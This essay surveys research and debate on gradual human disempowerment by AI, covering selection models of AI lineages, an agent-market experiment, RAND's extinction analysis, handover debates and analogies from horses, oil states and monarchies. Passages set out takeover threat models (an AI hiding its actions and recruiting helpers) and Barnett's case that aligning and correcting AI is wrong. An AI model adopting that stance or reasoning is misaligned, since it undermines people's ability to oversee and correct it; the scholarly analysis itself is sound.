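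The change could be abrupt if lineages can put resources into their own backup systems. In the example, a serving copy gives up 0.25 of its resources and gains 0.9 of repair, which is 3.6 units of repair per unit of resources. Once backups provide more repair per unit than that, selection favours moving all of those resources from people to backups. AI companies still employ people to do or supervise this kind of work, but nothing in the model implies that there would be a gradual warning before the switch.

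Growth alone can have the same effect. If total human help is fixed, each copy receives less as copies multiply. In the example, the best share falls from 30 to 20 per cent when the number of copies doubles, and to zero when it quadruples. If AI can keep growing without any human help, the loss is eventually permanent. Whether help runs short depends on what people are doing. A technician can replace only one server at a time, but a software patch repairs every copy at once, as Lo and Zhao assume in another part of their analysis.

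People may also leave the work of rewarding helpful AI to others. Finding out which systems deserve restoring takes effort, and people who never check still benefit from helpful AI. Lo and Zhao suppose that careful people, who check, and careless people, who don't, pass on their habits to their descendants. If both groups benefit equally, the careful people have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. If careful people benefit somewhat more, their habit can survive, but usually only if enough people share it from the start, because a few careful people can't make helping humans worthwhile for AI.

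This is the least realistic part of the model. Societies tax everyone to pay for food and aircraft inspectors rather than waiting for conscientious parents to outbreed the rest, and they could do the same for AI. This would require a government that still listens to the people who want the inspections.

Lo and Zhao also apply the insurance argument to human skills. People who can manage without AI are safe when it fails, but they are less productive in normal times. If AI fails in one human generation out of ten and independence reduces productivity by 30 per cent, selection favours keeping a third of people independent. As AI becomes more reliable, that share falls towards zero. Lo and Zhao compare this decline to gradual disempowerment, since nobody has to decide to give anything up.

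People can also reward AI in normal times, as customers already do when they pay for it. Lo and Zhao find that if these rewards go to the right copies and make up for what they lose by serving, selection favours full service however rare failures are. In the example, if rewards are targeted with perfect accuracy, a serving copy would need extra resources worth a quarter of its normal yield. This incentive is much more reliable than help after a disaster, but it works only while people have enough money to pay. In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income falls towards zero, so most people would need income from capital or the state to keep paying.

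### Whether people survive

Selection can favour some service to people but not enough for them to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that copies serving people make the human population grow, that self-directed copies make it shrink, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If each self-directed copy does as much harm as a serving copy does good, and these effects can grow without limit, at least half of all copies must serve people for the human population to survive. At the 30 per cent in the example, AI would go on multiplying while the human population declined towards zero.

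Lo and Zhao assume the harm rather than deriving it from what people produce, buy or eat. A self-directed system might do useful paid work and harm nobody. Their model also tracks the number of people but not their influence, so the country where everyone lives on a monthly payment would count as a success as long as its population did not shrink.

People are safer if AI cannot repair itself at all. As people die off, they can make fewer repairs, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. A smaller AI population does less harm, so people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that AI cannot drive the human population to zero under these conditions, assuming that human repair capacity shrinks to zero as people disappear and that the harm AI can do has an upper limit. The proof does not rule out enormous human losses. In one of their simulations, AI multiplies, people decline, AI collapses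 for lack of repairs, people recover, and then the AI population grows again.

Luck matters more when AI can repair itself but human help still makes a difference. A growing human population can then offer more help, which makes serving people more worthwhile for AI, and that service helps the population grow further. A decline reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and in 52 per cent of them service reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one of these, five failures in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. In another run, with only one early failure, AI grew too fast and people declined towards extinction.

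Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of assumptions at random, all without self-repair. Selection favoured enough service for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of them. With self-repair at a tenth of human repair, it favoured no service at all in 95 per cent. With no self-repair but rewards in normal times worth 20 per cent of a copy's yield, it favoured enough service in 36.4 per cent. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows realistic values for most of the assumptions. The comparison still suggests that insurance against failures is a fragile protection for people, and that regular rewards would protect them better.

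Selection could also be slow. In simulations with about two AI generations a year, populations that began by mostly serving people typically took 12 to 45 human generations (at least 300 years) to approach the level that selection favoured. Companies could choose to change their systems' behaviour much faster than selection would.

### Who does the selecting

The model treats AI lineages as if they competed and reproduced like wild animals, although companies decide which systems to train, sell and retire. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich respond to the claim that market competition would breed selfish, power-hungry AI by arguing that AI is more like a domestic animal. They accept that AI meets the minimum conditions for natural selection, because systems vary, some spread more than others, and new versions inherit features from old ones. Dogs meet these conditions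 too, but many breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly concludes that people select AI for usefulness, which favours submissive and flattering systems over domineering ones.

Boudry and Friederich do not think fierce competition changes this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators set standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many uses and engineers poorly understand how it works. They also warn that even domesticated AI could be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AI.

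This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will become selfish by default, but Lo and Zhao's argument does not depend on AI being selfish. Companies that put all their earnings into copying their best-selling systems would produce the same growth as self-directed lineages, and could overtake companies that spent a quarter of their resources on public health.

Company ownership causes a different problem for the model. In Lo and Zhao's model, people restore whichever AI has benefited people. After a real failure, a company's engineers would probably restore whatever earns the most money. The insurance would then reward AI for serving the company and its customers, but not necessarily people in general, especially if many of the customers are other automated companies. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that selection through companies might work differently, but leave it for later research.

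People who control the selection can also get results they never wanted. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI agents sums with five-digit numbers to solve. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each answer earned 100 units of currency. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one and gave it a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

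In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid for every token (a fragment of text) they wrote. They wrote about half as much, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right. By the end, some agents had instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy did not fall in a comparison group where the experimenters removed agents at random, so rewording the instructions did not cause the drop by itself. The agents received no feedback and never learned the rules of their market, so none of them could have been scheming.

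Customers would stop paying if they noticed that nine in ten answers were wrong, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that checking would protect many real markets. They point out that in other markets people cannot check or do not bother to. The experiment used a single model and a breeding procedure the researchers built, so it shows that selection can work this way but not how often it does. The experiment also weakens the comparison with dogs, because a breeder can see that a dog bites, while someone who selects AI on price may not see what else is changing.

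In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They fear that ecosystem scenarios could lead to AI that replaces or dominates people. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, they call for absolute central human control over how AI reproduces. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision would be a grave danger. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry adds that natural selection is known to work in computers as well as in living things.

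The two philosophers expect very capable AI to plan its own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. That would make selfishness less likely, but people would no longer choose the successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will decide which systems receive computing resources "at least initially". People could lose that role without any AI escaping. A company might let an AI system decide which models to train next because the system predicts sales better than the managers do, and the company's customers might let their own AI systems decide which models to buy. People could still stop any of these systems, but they would no longer select AI for how well it served them.

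## Whether irrelevance would end in extinction, and whether it would be as bad

People who no longer matter to the economy or the state would die out only if they also lost what they need to live, or had too few children. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this possibility. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a reply to a survey, one of them says that complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, either quickly through rogue AI or through gradual loss of influence.

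### From powerlessness to death

One possible route to extinction is that machine companies outbid people for land and energy until most people cannot afford food. This could happen even if each AI system took only a little. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, compares many such systems to a plague of locusts. But high prices starve only people who have neither land nor enough income. A farmer who owns her fields can refuse to sell, and a state that taxes machine companies can buy food for everyone else. For prices to kill everyone, redistribution would have to fail in every country, and courts would have to stop upholding farmers' title to their land.

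People could also lose access to goods they can still afford. If nearly all customers are machines, companies may stop making tractor parts, fertiliser and insulin. This would cause extinction only if people could neither make substitutes nor farm without them. Haff estimates that the world held perhaps 10 million people without modern technology, which suggests that a breakdown could kill almost everyone but leave some survivors. The survivors would need land, seeds and skills that few people have now.

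A government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to protect them from floods, epidemics or toxic waste. Neglect would shorten lives, but people have survived under many governments that did little for them. Extinction would take something more, such as pollution that made the whole planet uninhabitable.

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a 2024 post, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works on health technology, describes industries automating until together they can sustain an economy with no people in it. In his scenario, that economy then kills people through pollution, resource depletion, war or all three. Critch put the chance of extinction by this route at 50 per cent, on top of 35 per cent for an early loss of control, with everyone dead by 2050.

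These figures are one person's judgement, and the estimate for gradual extinction depends on Critch's expectation that an increasingly powerful group of people will be content with extinction. One commenter replied that most people with economic or political power would strongly oppose it, so the hard part would be agreeing that it was coming, and AI could help with that. Another doubted that the gradual process would be what killed everyone, because such advanced technology could do so much faster.

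People could also die out peacefully, perhaps because they preferred AI companions to partners and children. If each generation were half the size of the last, 8 billion people would become fewer than 1,000 in 23 generations, or roughly 700 years. But extinction by this route also requires every group to keep shrinking. A single community of 1 million people that grew by half in each generation would have about 11 billion members by then.

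### How hard it is to kill everyone

In 2025 the American research institute RAND published a study of whether an AI could exterminate people if it set out to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarises it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out, and tried to prove it wrong.

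Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, because there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team concluded that a combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. People could escape ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic produced in a year, would leave nowhere habitable.

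Vermeer lists four things that the AI would need:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to win human helpers and hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people.

He writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which is good evidence against drift causing a sudden, unplanned extinction. But a world that had drifted far enough would already meet two of the four conditions, because companies would have paid for machines that run the chemical plants and maintain themselves. Concealment would also be easier if people had stopped checking. Drift would therefore make extinction much easier to cause for any person or machine that later adopted it as a goal, though drift would not supply that goal.

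*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control in this way could then exterminate people by any method, taking as long as it liked. People's fate after a conquest also depends heavily on what the conqueror wants. Most Dutch people survived the occupation, but the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

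Irrelevance might remove one motive for violence. Bales argues that AI has most reason to control people when its abilities fall in a "Goldilocks zone", where it can overpower them but can still use their labour or has to fear their interference. AI far beyond that zone might leave people alone, but it would also have less reason to avoid harming them. Humanity would also have lost a safeguard it has today, which is that people who care whether humanity continues make many of the decisions that affect its survival.

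Keeping people alive might cost a rich machine economy very little. If the economy grew a thousandfold, today's world output would be 0.1 per cent of it, so a few owners who cared about people could support everyone. Land is the exception, because it does not grow with the economy. Farms cover nearly half of the world's habitable land, and people would still need them unless food could be made without farmland. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can die out even though AI gives them some help, so a little generosity may not always be enough. Even so, everyone would starve amid such wealth only if almost nobody with resources to spare wanted people to live.

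### When powerlessness is an existential catastrophe

Irrelevance could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died of it. Bales quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition includes any event that permanently and drastically destroys the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates permanent harm from harm that people can eventually reverse, using the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition would cover a century of powerlessness followed by recovery.

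It is hard to establish that a loss of influence is permanent, because even a small chance of recovery adds up if it persists. If people have a 5 per cent chance of regaining their influence in each decade, the chance that they are still powerless after 500 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If the chance instead starts at 5 per cent and halves every decade, they have about a 90 per cent chance of never recovering. The two cases are identical in the first decade, so no one could distinguish them by surveying how little influence people had then.

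Sienicki and Sienicki's test of permanence is whether people have a realistic way back, and several things could remove it. People might forget skills such as running a power grid, and by the time they relearned them from books, the machines might have changed beyond recognition. If the systems repaired themselves, no breakdown would give people a chance to regain control. People who had never governed might not want to. But drift into irrelevance involves no ruler determined to keep people out, so its permanence is harder to prove than that of a hostile takeover.

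Bostrom's and Ord's definitions may also lead to different conclusions about a world in which people are powerless and machines flourish. Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include machines, so such a world could count as a success. Ord's refers to humanity, so the conclusion depends on whether humanity includes its machine descendants.

### Whether it would be as bad

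How irrelevance compares with extinction depends on why extinction is bad. Some philosophers think it is bad only because of the early deaths, fear and grief involved in dying out. If they are right, comfortable irrelevance would be far better. Others think extinction is also bad because it prevents everything that later generations would have experienced and achieved. Irrelevance would prevent some of those achievements, but later generations would still live, and many of their lives might be good.

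Bales shows that people need not lose when AI gains power. He distinguishes power over others from the power to do things. Gaining illegitimate power over someone comes at that person's expense, but a researcher who cures cancer makes both herself and her patients more powerful. The standard argument that AI will seek power concerns the power to do things. People would lose if AI took scarce resources or used its abilities to rule them. Bales thinks the most radical outcomes require AI with goals of enormous scale, and he finds the existing arguments for expecting such AI speculative.

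He mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is bad, noting that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. In his most instructive case, people keep control of Earth and live well while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity has almost no say in civilisation as a whole but still governs itself. That seems much less bad than extinction, and much better than the life of the citizens with the monthly payment, who do not control even their own country. People would miss the power to run their own affairs more than their share of control over civilisation as a whole.

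Matthew Barnett goes further and argues that peaceful disempowerment could be good. By peaceful he means that nobody steals human property or poisons the planet, and that people keep their legal rights while their share of wealth and authority shrinks. He thinks that advanced AI will probably have experiences and preferences that matter morally, and that it would be wrong to deny it freedom because it is not biological. He compares accepting this change to the way parents accept that their children will grow up and take over. He also asks readers to imagine engineers who design people to serve their parents and forcibly correct them if they want anything else. Most people would be appalled, and he thinks much talk of aligning AI follows the same logic. He accepts that there are practical reasons for caution, since people have long experience of how children turn out and none of how AI will.

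Even if he is right about machine minds, equal treatment would give them a share in decisions, not all the decisions. A grown child gets one vote alongside her parents, but an AI could copy itself until it outvoted everybody. Bales allows that AI systems might justly have more influence if they had moral status and outnumbered people, but adds that this is no reason to create such a world. There is also a chance that machines experience nothing, in which case people would have given up their future for nobody's benefit. If machines do have experiences, waiting has a moral drawback, because they would be serving others without a choice in the meantime. But people could still hand over control later, and they might be unable to take it back once they had.

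In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, Danaher argues that people could be better off if nobody needed them to be useful. People become obsolete when their abilities no longer meet the standards around them, as happened to the "human computers" who did arithmetic for scientists and armies. Danaher thinks many of these standards are worth escaping. In Nazi Germany, a man too old or weak to fight might have been freer to resist the regime's demands than a fit young one. In modern economies, most people have to work to survive, whether or not they like what employers expect of them. He proposes a culture that values activities such as friendship and games for their own sake. People still enjoy chess, for example, even though machines have long played it better.

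This is a good reason not to treat the loss of jobs as a tragedy in itself, but Danaher is writing about usefulness, not power. He also assumes that the society treats its obsolete members humanely, which people without influence could not insist on. The Nazi regime murdered disabled people partly because it considered them useless. A parliament whose votes changed nothing would also have lost its purpose, whereas a chess player can enjoy a game that changes nothing outside it.

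### Rule by a kind machine

Some people who build AI appear to regard benevolent machine rule as acceptable, and some as good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule a permanently disempowered humanity. He said he would prefer something else, but that this was much better than everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, and she writes that many people there consider this one of the better outcomes. She had also overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better took its place, as Critch's forecast requires, though she does not think this view is common.

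One unnamed employee and a newcomer's impressions show that the idea circulates among AI developers, but not how many of them accept it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handing over control. That estimate does not come from a survey, and the same author says the public strongly dislikes the idea.

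Company leaders publicly reject handing control to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta have also warned against a handover or a loss of human control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). In these statements, none of them explains how people would stay in charge.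 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that the companies have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

Self-government is hardest to defend when the alternative is a kind and competent ruler. The philosophers Philip Pettit and Robert Sparrow, whom Bales cites, answer that one party dominates another if it could control them without having to respect their interests, even if it never does so. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, and people under a kind AI would still live at its discretion. This argument fits rule by a single machine better than drift, in which there may be no master.

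Another defence of self-government covers both. Every government makes mistakes, and the people affected are often the first to notice and have the most reason to want them corrected. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and where the consent of most of humanity would come from. Voters who misjudged the AI could correct their mistake only if they could take back control. Otherwise they would have to be right the first time, because later generations would also have to live with their decision.

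### Different dangers, different remedies

Someone who wanted to prevent both extinction and irrelevance would have to watch for different things and act through different institutions.

| | Extinction | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | AI that conceals its actions or seeks access to weapons, germs or chemical plants | Managers and officials who can no longer overrule AI, or never try |
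| Way back | None | Possible while people can still replace the systems or change the rules |
| Who can act | AI developers, security services and public health agencies | Legislators, voters, companies and trade unions, while institutions still need people |
| Remedies that help mainly with this danger | Pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases | Wide ownership of capital, legal rights to overrule AI, industries that serve people |

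The remedies for extinction in the table, which Vermeer recommends, would save lives whatever the cause of a disaster, but they would not help a citizen whose vote no longer mattered. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch wants to preserve industries that care for people, such as health care, so that some businesses keep a commercial interest in human survival. This might slow the drift towards irrelevance, but it would not stop an AI that had decided to release a germ. When a commenter asked how people could keep such protections without economic, political or military power, Critch answered that they could not, and would have to keep some of that power.

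Some measures address both dangers. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to get reports on how much of AI companies' own work has been automated. Governments could use these reports to spot both a system about to escape control and a company whose staff no longer make the decisions. Halting the development of superintelligent AI would also reduce both dangers, though Vermeer opposes a shutdown because people would lose the benefits of AI to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

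Other measures would reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of irrelevance. A commenter on Critch's post proposed that the government nationalise advanced AI and deny access to everyone outside the project. That might make it harder for a dangerous system to escape or for terrorists to steal one. It would also give the government control of the most powerful machines, and citizens would have to trust it to keep listening to them.

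## Historical comparisons: horses, oil states, kings and organised resistance

No society has yet run without human labour, so the closest evidence comes from groups that lost their usefulness or power, and from governments that could fund themselves without taxing their citizens.

### Horses

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief warned for years that workers might lose their jobs to machines, as farm horses had. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used horses to criticise the usual measure of productivity, output divided by the number of workers. If a farm goes from ten horses to one and brings in the same harvest, output per horse rises tenfold, but nine horses have no work. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that the human role in production would shrink "just as the role of horses in agricultural production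 decreased".

New technology was good for horses for most of the nineteenth century. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. By 1960 only three million horses were left, according to figures from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in Equitable Growth's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. Commonweal gives 20 million for 1915 and 4.5 million for 1959, so the fall was between 78 and 86 per cent.

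*Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why internal combustion engines replaced working horses when railways had not. Trains displaced nearly all the coaches between Liverpool and Manchester, from 29 a day in early 1830 to one in 1833. But trains could not deliver to people's doors, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine later took over short journeys and farm work, but slowly. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 per cent relied on tractors alone.

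The same essay uses horses to show why comparative advantage may not protect workers. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. The farmer gains by keeping the horse only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than a day's upkeep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors reduced demand for it, but horses still became too expensive to keep. In the comments, the essay's author suggests that stabling, vets and the farmer's time had not become cheaper. He concedes that this weakens the comparison, since AI might make nearly everything people need cheaper.

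The number of horses on American farms fell without anyone having to attack them. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 19,000 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, and even in the worst years fewer than half did. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, so much of the decline probably came from breeding fewer new ones.

The comparison has so far been a poor forecast for workers. American unemployment was above 10 per cent when Leontief wrote in 1982, and he feared that it would keep rising from one recession to the next. It has since fallen to 5.5 per cent or lower several times, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out, and the harm from technology has come more through unequal wages and disruption to workers' lives. VoxEU's *The race between machines and humans* lists similar alarms from John Maynard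 Keynes in 1930 and Robert Heilbroner in 1965. This record is good evidence that machines that do some jobs won't cause mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about machines that do every job. A forecaster in 1900 who relied on the horse's record would have been just as confident that horses would stay in work.

The comparison fails when extended from work to power. Horses owned nothing and could not vote, and the economy had never been run for their benefit. A horse without work had no other claim on its feed, whereas a person without a job may have savings, a pension and a representative in parliament. The decision to replace horses was also made by people, not by horses. Amish communities restrict tractors and still farm with horses, which shows that horses could keep their work where the people in charge wanted them to. Leontief's comparison therefore supports the claim that people could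 become economically irrelevant, but whether they would also lose control depends on what they do with their property and votes.

### Governments that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies to a rentier state. The Belfer Center (2026) defines rent here as income that comes from outside the country, takes little work to earn and goes mainly to the government. The idea owes much to the economist Hazem Beblawi and a book he edited with Giacomo Luciani in 1987. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force, so citizens have less to bargain with.

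In a review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2011) had disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, arguing that oil states may be less democratic for reasons unrelated to oil. They therefore compared countries with their own pasts, using data from as far back as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight showed an association between more resource income and less democracy, while 19 showed an association with more democracy and 26 showed no clear pattern.

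Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. One was that Haber and Menaldo had no comparison group for their 53 countries. Most oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil democratised further and faster. Similarly, a drug trial without a control group can't show whether patients who improved on the drug would have improved more without it.

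Their other objection was that governments did not receive most of the oil money until the 1970s. Foreign companies kept much of it until governments nationalised their assets or forced better terms on them. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. The table gives the yearly chance that a country would become democratic, with oil producers defined by two levels of oil income per person.

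| Period | Oil income that counts as a producer | Other countries | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | over $100 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | over $100 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1940–1980 | over $500 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | over $500 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made no visible difference to whether dictatorships became democratic, but afterwards it made a large one. At the yearly rates for the $100 threshold, a dictatorship without oil would have had a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic between 1981 and 2002, compared with 29 per cent for one with oil.

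Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the reason, because the data on it are too poor. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the date they choose for the change. If they choose 1980, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points if they choose 1984. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil income accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in these scores.

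The most relevant result for AI comes from research cited by Andersen and Ross, in which oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, comparing 12 oil countries with weighted averages of countries that had been similar beforehand but had no oil shock. Most of the 12 became less democratic than their comparison in the long run, but those that were highly democratic from the start did not.

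Guyana is a recent test of the resource curse. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and the government's budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 the ruling party lost an election and refused for five months to hand over power. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) blame ethnic division and winner-take-all elections rather than oil, based on 11 interviews and a study of the country's political history. The same party had refused to accept defeat in 1997 and 2001, and a president from the rival party suspended parliament in 2014, before anyone had found the oil. But commercial production began only in 2019, so it is early to conclude that Guyana has escaped the curse.

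### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory to AI. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people both because people bring in money and because they can threaten those in power. For example, a state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have no financial reason to keep schools open. Parents might still want human teachers but would have no wages to pay them with.

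Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so even a dictator has some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. AI would keep improving and could replace the soldiers and officials too.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, Saudi Arabia 75 per cent, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining. They write that the curse is taking hold when the revenues of rich countries come to look like those of these three countries. But their own figures make this a poor warning sign. Norway and the Congo depend on resources to almost the same degree, but Norway has a public fund worth more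 than $300,000 per citizen, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese live on less than $2.15 a day.

Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to its institutions, since it was a stable democracy with little corruption long before it found oil. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything. The objection is fair, but the study of 12 countries supports Drago and Laine's explanation and makes their conclusion less gloomy for established democracies than for other countries.

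The Intelligence Curse also compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, a better-matched pair taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who still ruled them in 2014 took power. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

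Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's spent money on their people because they feared a revolt. If so, Omanis had influence even though they didn't fund the government, because they could overthrow it. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a state with AI, which could detect nearly every plot and put down an uprising with drones. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated police to have much the same effect. On this reading, a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes is more dangerous to them if it also no longer fears them, and no oil state has yet fully reached that point.

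AI money also differs from today's oil money in who receives it. Most of it now goes to companies, as most oil money did before the 1970s, a period in which Andersen and Ross found no sign that oil harmed democracy. If AI followed the same pattern, the danger to democracy would grow once governments took most of the profits. Yet governments would need a large share of the profits to pay everyone an income. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid this danger but create another by making their owners more powerful.

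### Soldiers, taxpayers and the vote

Some famous cases fit Charles Tilly's idea that states gave people rights because the states needed their taxes and military service. Charles I of England ruled for eleven years without a parliament, then called one in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, and let men who had served in the war vote at 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when men too young to vote were being drafted for Vietnam.

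War led rulers to raise taxes at home only when they had no easier source of money. In the discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a co-author quotes the sociologist Miguel Centeno, who found that Latin American wars in the nineteenth century seldom led to higher domestic taxes because governments borrowed abroad or sold commodities instead. Peru relied on selling guano, bird droppings that European farmers used as fertiliser, and abolished other taxes as if the guano would never run out. Spain's Habsburg kings had American silver, while England had no such income and had to build a state that could tax. These cases support the part of Tilly's theory that matters for AI, since outside income did make states less dependent on their people. But Centeno was explaining how strong states became, not how many people could vote in them.

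The evidence on voting is much more mixed. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. The Soviet Union put tens of millions of people in uniform and never let them vote its rulers out. Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most of them from the polls. Some people also gained the vote without being needed as soldiers. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, without asking them to fight.

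Rights have also survived the end of conscription. Britain's last conscripts left the forces in 1963, and six years later it extended the vote to 18-year-olds. The United States ended its draft in 1973 without taking the vote from anyone. The survival of rights therefore does not seem to depend directly on the need for soldiers. However, these governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so they lost only one of their reasons to listen to them. These cases give some reason to hope that rights can outlast their original causes, but they don't show that rights would survive if governments no longer needed their citizens as soldiers, workers or taxpayers.

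### Kings

A king can lose nearly all his power and keep his title. Kulveit used the example of the British monarchy to argue against Davidson, who expects the people at the top to stay in control of aligned AI. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the crown in the thirteenth century. Medieval kings had a large say in what these officials collected and could spend the money. Today's king has almost no such power, though the officials still act in his name. Kulveit suggests that people might likewise remain the nominal owners and rulers of institutions that AI runs.

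Another participant in that discussion replied that it took violence to strip kings of their power. Parliament's supporters fought Charles I and beheaded him. His son James II lost the throne after he too defied Parliament, and the American colonists fought a war over taxes. The French then executed Louis XVI. After that, British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. The participant argued that the equivalent would be AI systems seizing a few countries by force and the other countries surrendering, which is much closer to an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

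The reply is right about the turning points, but some of the later changes fit Kulveit's account better. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne in 1708, and the right to do so lapsed through disuse without anyone abolishing it. Force may have settled who would win a confrontation, and the crown then lost its remaining powers mostly through custom.

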